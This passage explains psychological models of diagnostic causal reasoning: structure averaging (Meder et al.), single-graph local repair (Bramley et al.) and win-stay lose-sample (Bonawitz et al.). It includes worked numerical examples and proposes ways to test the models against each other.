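A doctor who sees a symptom may want to know whether a particular substance caused it, or at least whether the patient has been exposed. Björn Meder, Ralf Mayrhofer and Michael Waldmann argued in *Structure Induction in Diagnostic Causal Reasoning* (2014) that knowing the share of past patients with the symptom who had been exposed is not enough, because the association in those cases might be a coincidence. Their model includes two causal structures, one with an arrow from cause to effect and one without. It calculates the probability of the cause under each structure, then averages the results, weighted by the structures' posterior probabilities.

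Consider two invented sets of records, each with ten exposed and ten unexposed patients. In both, three quarters of the patients with the symptom had been exposed:

| | Strong records | Weak records |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed patients with the symptom | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Unexposed patients with the symptom | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Observed share of symptomatic patients exposed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Credence in an arrow | 0.95 | 0.41 |
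| Probability of exposure if there is an arrow | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Probability of exposure if there is not | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Averaged probability of exposure | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The credences use the earlier closed form, with uniform priors and even odds on the arrow. An agent that relied on the observed share would say 0.75 both times, while one that averages over structures should be much less confident with the weak records.

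Meder and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in two studies. People's diagnostic judgements depended on both the observed share and how strongly the cause seemed to produce the effect, and the averaging model explained these judgements better than rival theories did. This is good evidence that people take the possibility of no arrow into account, but weaker evidence that any one person averages. If 41% of people looking at the weak records decided that there was an arrow and answered 0.67, and the rest decided that there wasn't and answered 0.50, the group's mean would also be 0.57.

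### Keeping one graph and repairing it

Two other lines of research suggest that people do consider one hypothesis at a time. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), by Neil Bramley, Peter Dayan, Thomas Griffiths and David Lagnado, is named after the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of science to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time. In their model, a learner holds a single graph and, as evidence comes in, reconsiders individual connections while leaving the rest alone. This is close to the computer's method of changing one arrow at a time, except that a person makes only a few changes before moving on and doesn't keep a record of every graph visited.

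Bramley and colleagues found support for the model in three experiments where people intervened on the parts of a system to find out how they were connected. This kind of learner saves a great deal of effort, but its conclusions depend on where it starts. Suppose a learner holds the direct graph and then sees gene tests in which 16 of 20 people match. It can explain the results by adding the arrow G → S, which gives the chain G → S → C. It then does better than the agent with only two complete hypotheses, whose credence that smoking causes cancer wrongly fell to 0.03. But if the gene hypothesis were true, the learner would have to add G → C and then remove S → C, and it might stop before making both changes.

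Elizabeth Bonawitz, Stephanie Denison, Alison Gopnik and Thomas Griffiths propose a different shortcut in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (2014). A learner starts with one hypothesis drawn at random from the prior. After each observation, the learner keeps that hypothesis with a probability that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted it. Otherwise the learner draws a new one from the current posterior.

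In one version, the probability of keeping a hypothesis h is P(data | h), the probability it gave to the observation. If the learner's chance of holding h was P(h) before the observation, its chance afterwards is:

P(h) × P(data | h) + [1 − P(data)] × P(h | data) = P(h | data)

The first term covers learners who kept h. By Bayes' rule, it equals P(data) × P(h | data), so the two terms add up to the posterior. In a large group of such learners, the share holding each hypothesis therefore matches its posterior probability, even though each learner holds only one.

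Suppose that in the running example, 600 of 1,000 learners hold the direct hypothesis, 400 hold the gene hypothesis, and all of them meet a smoker carrying the gene. That observation had probability 0.25 under the direct hypothesis and 0.40 under the gene hypothesis, so 150 learners in the first group and 160 in the second keep their hypothesis. The other 690 draw again, and 48% of them get the direct hypothesis. About 484 learners then hold the direct hypothesis, which matches the single agent's credence of 0.48.

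An experimenter has to follow individuals to tell such learners from people who draw a new hypothesis every time. If everyone drew again, each person would have a 48% chance of holding the direct hypothesis, whereas under this rule the chance is 61% for those who held it before and 29% for those who didn't. Bonawitz and colleagues asked adults and preschool children for a new guess after each piece of evidence in two causal learning tasks, one in which causes always worked and one in which they worked only some of the time. Both age groups' guesses were consistent with the rule.

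The rule saves the learner from keeping track of every hypothesis, but the learner must still draw a new one from the posterior whenever they abandon the current one. Drawing from the posterior is easy when there are a few possibilities, but with ten variables it is the problem that the computer methods are meant to solve. Local repairs like those in Bramley and colleagues' model are one way to get an approximate draw.

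### Do these findings conflict?

These accounts can both hold, because the evidence doesn't require either to describe what a person does in every causal task. Meder and colleagues' task involved two structures, and a person might well be able to weigh two against each other. Four variables already allow 543 graphs, and nobody is likely to average over all of them. A background theory can rule out many graphs beforehand, but several plausible ones may remain.

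The studies also asked for different kinds of answers. People can express doubt between two structures when they rate how likely a cause is, but not when they draw one graph or choose one hypothesis. Someone with credence 0.6 in one graph and 0.4 in another would then have to report just one. The stronger evidence that people consider only one hypothesis at a time is that their next answer depends on their last one more than the evidence would explain. But someone who considered several graphs and always reported the most probable one could also produce this pattern, because they would rarely change their answer.

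A better test would look at each person's ratings instead of the mean. For the weak records, a person who averages over the structures should answer about 0.57. People who settle on one structure should answer near either 0.50 or 0.67, and some should switch from one to the other when asked again after more evidence. These two values are close together, so the experiment would need records for which the structures imply ratings that are further apart.
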